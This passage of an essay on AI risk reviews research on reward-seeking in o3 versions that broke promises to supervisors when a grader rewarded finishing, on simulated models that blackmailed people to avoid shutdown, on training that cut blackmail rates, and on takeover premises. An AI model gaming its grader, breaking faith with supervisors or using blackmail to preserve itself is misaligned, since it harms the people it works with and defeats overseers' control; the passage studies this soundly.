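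Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its developer's leadership. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred finished tasks to honesty while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

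| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but its honesty mostly disappeared when it believed the opposite. In this test, further training had made it much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted.

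If an AI's kindness to people worked the same way, it would be instrumental, and premise 1 could be true of an AI that had always treated people well. The AI would have reason to be kind only while good scores were useful to it, just as people's research value would protect them only while its research needed them. An AI that had taken over might control the grader or no longer care about its scores.

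This experiment involved broken promises rather than deaths, and it used versions of o3 without the safety training that released models receive. Højmark and colleagues also show examples of models recognising such tests and choosing the answer they thought the testers wanted. The finding is therefore a reason for concern about what reinforcement learning can do, but it does not measure how released models regard people.

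### Would learned values last?

Heylighen is more optimistic because he thinks language models absorb human values from text and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. But the 2025 simulations suggest that a model may not need such a drive to act against people. Some models resorted to blackmail after receiving an ordinary goal and learning that someone was about to shut them down. They could infer that shutdown would prevent them from achieving the goal, which is the mechanism Omohundro predicted. Human writing also contains many ruthless characters, including fictional AIs. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19% by adding training documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. Text can evidently teach a model good values, but which values it learns depends on the text and on its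 later training.

Later training is the main reason to doubt that good values would survive in a much more capable system. Christiano argued that continued training would remove an AI's kindness only if kindness made it do worse in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behavior, so good values were an advantage. The training that Højmark and colleagues studied rewarded ability, and it made o3 more willing to favor what the grader would reward over what its developers wanted. Developers will probably need much more of that kind of training to build a superintelligence. If some of it rewards models for finishing tasks at other people's expense, it could weaken the concern for people that a model had when it was less capable.

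More capable models won't necessarily be more dangerous. Among recent Claude models, the measured attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. A more capable model may also understand better whom its actions would hurt, but Mythos 5 attacked even though it could already explain this when asked.
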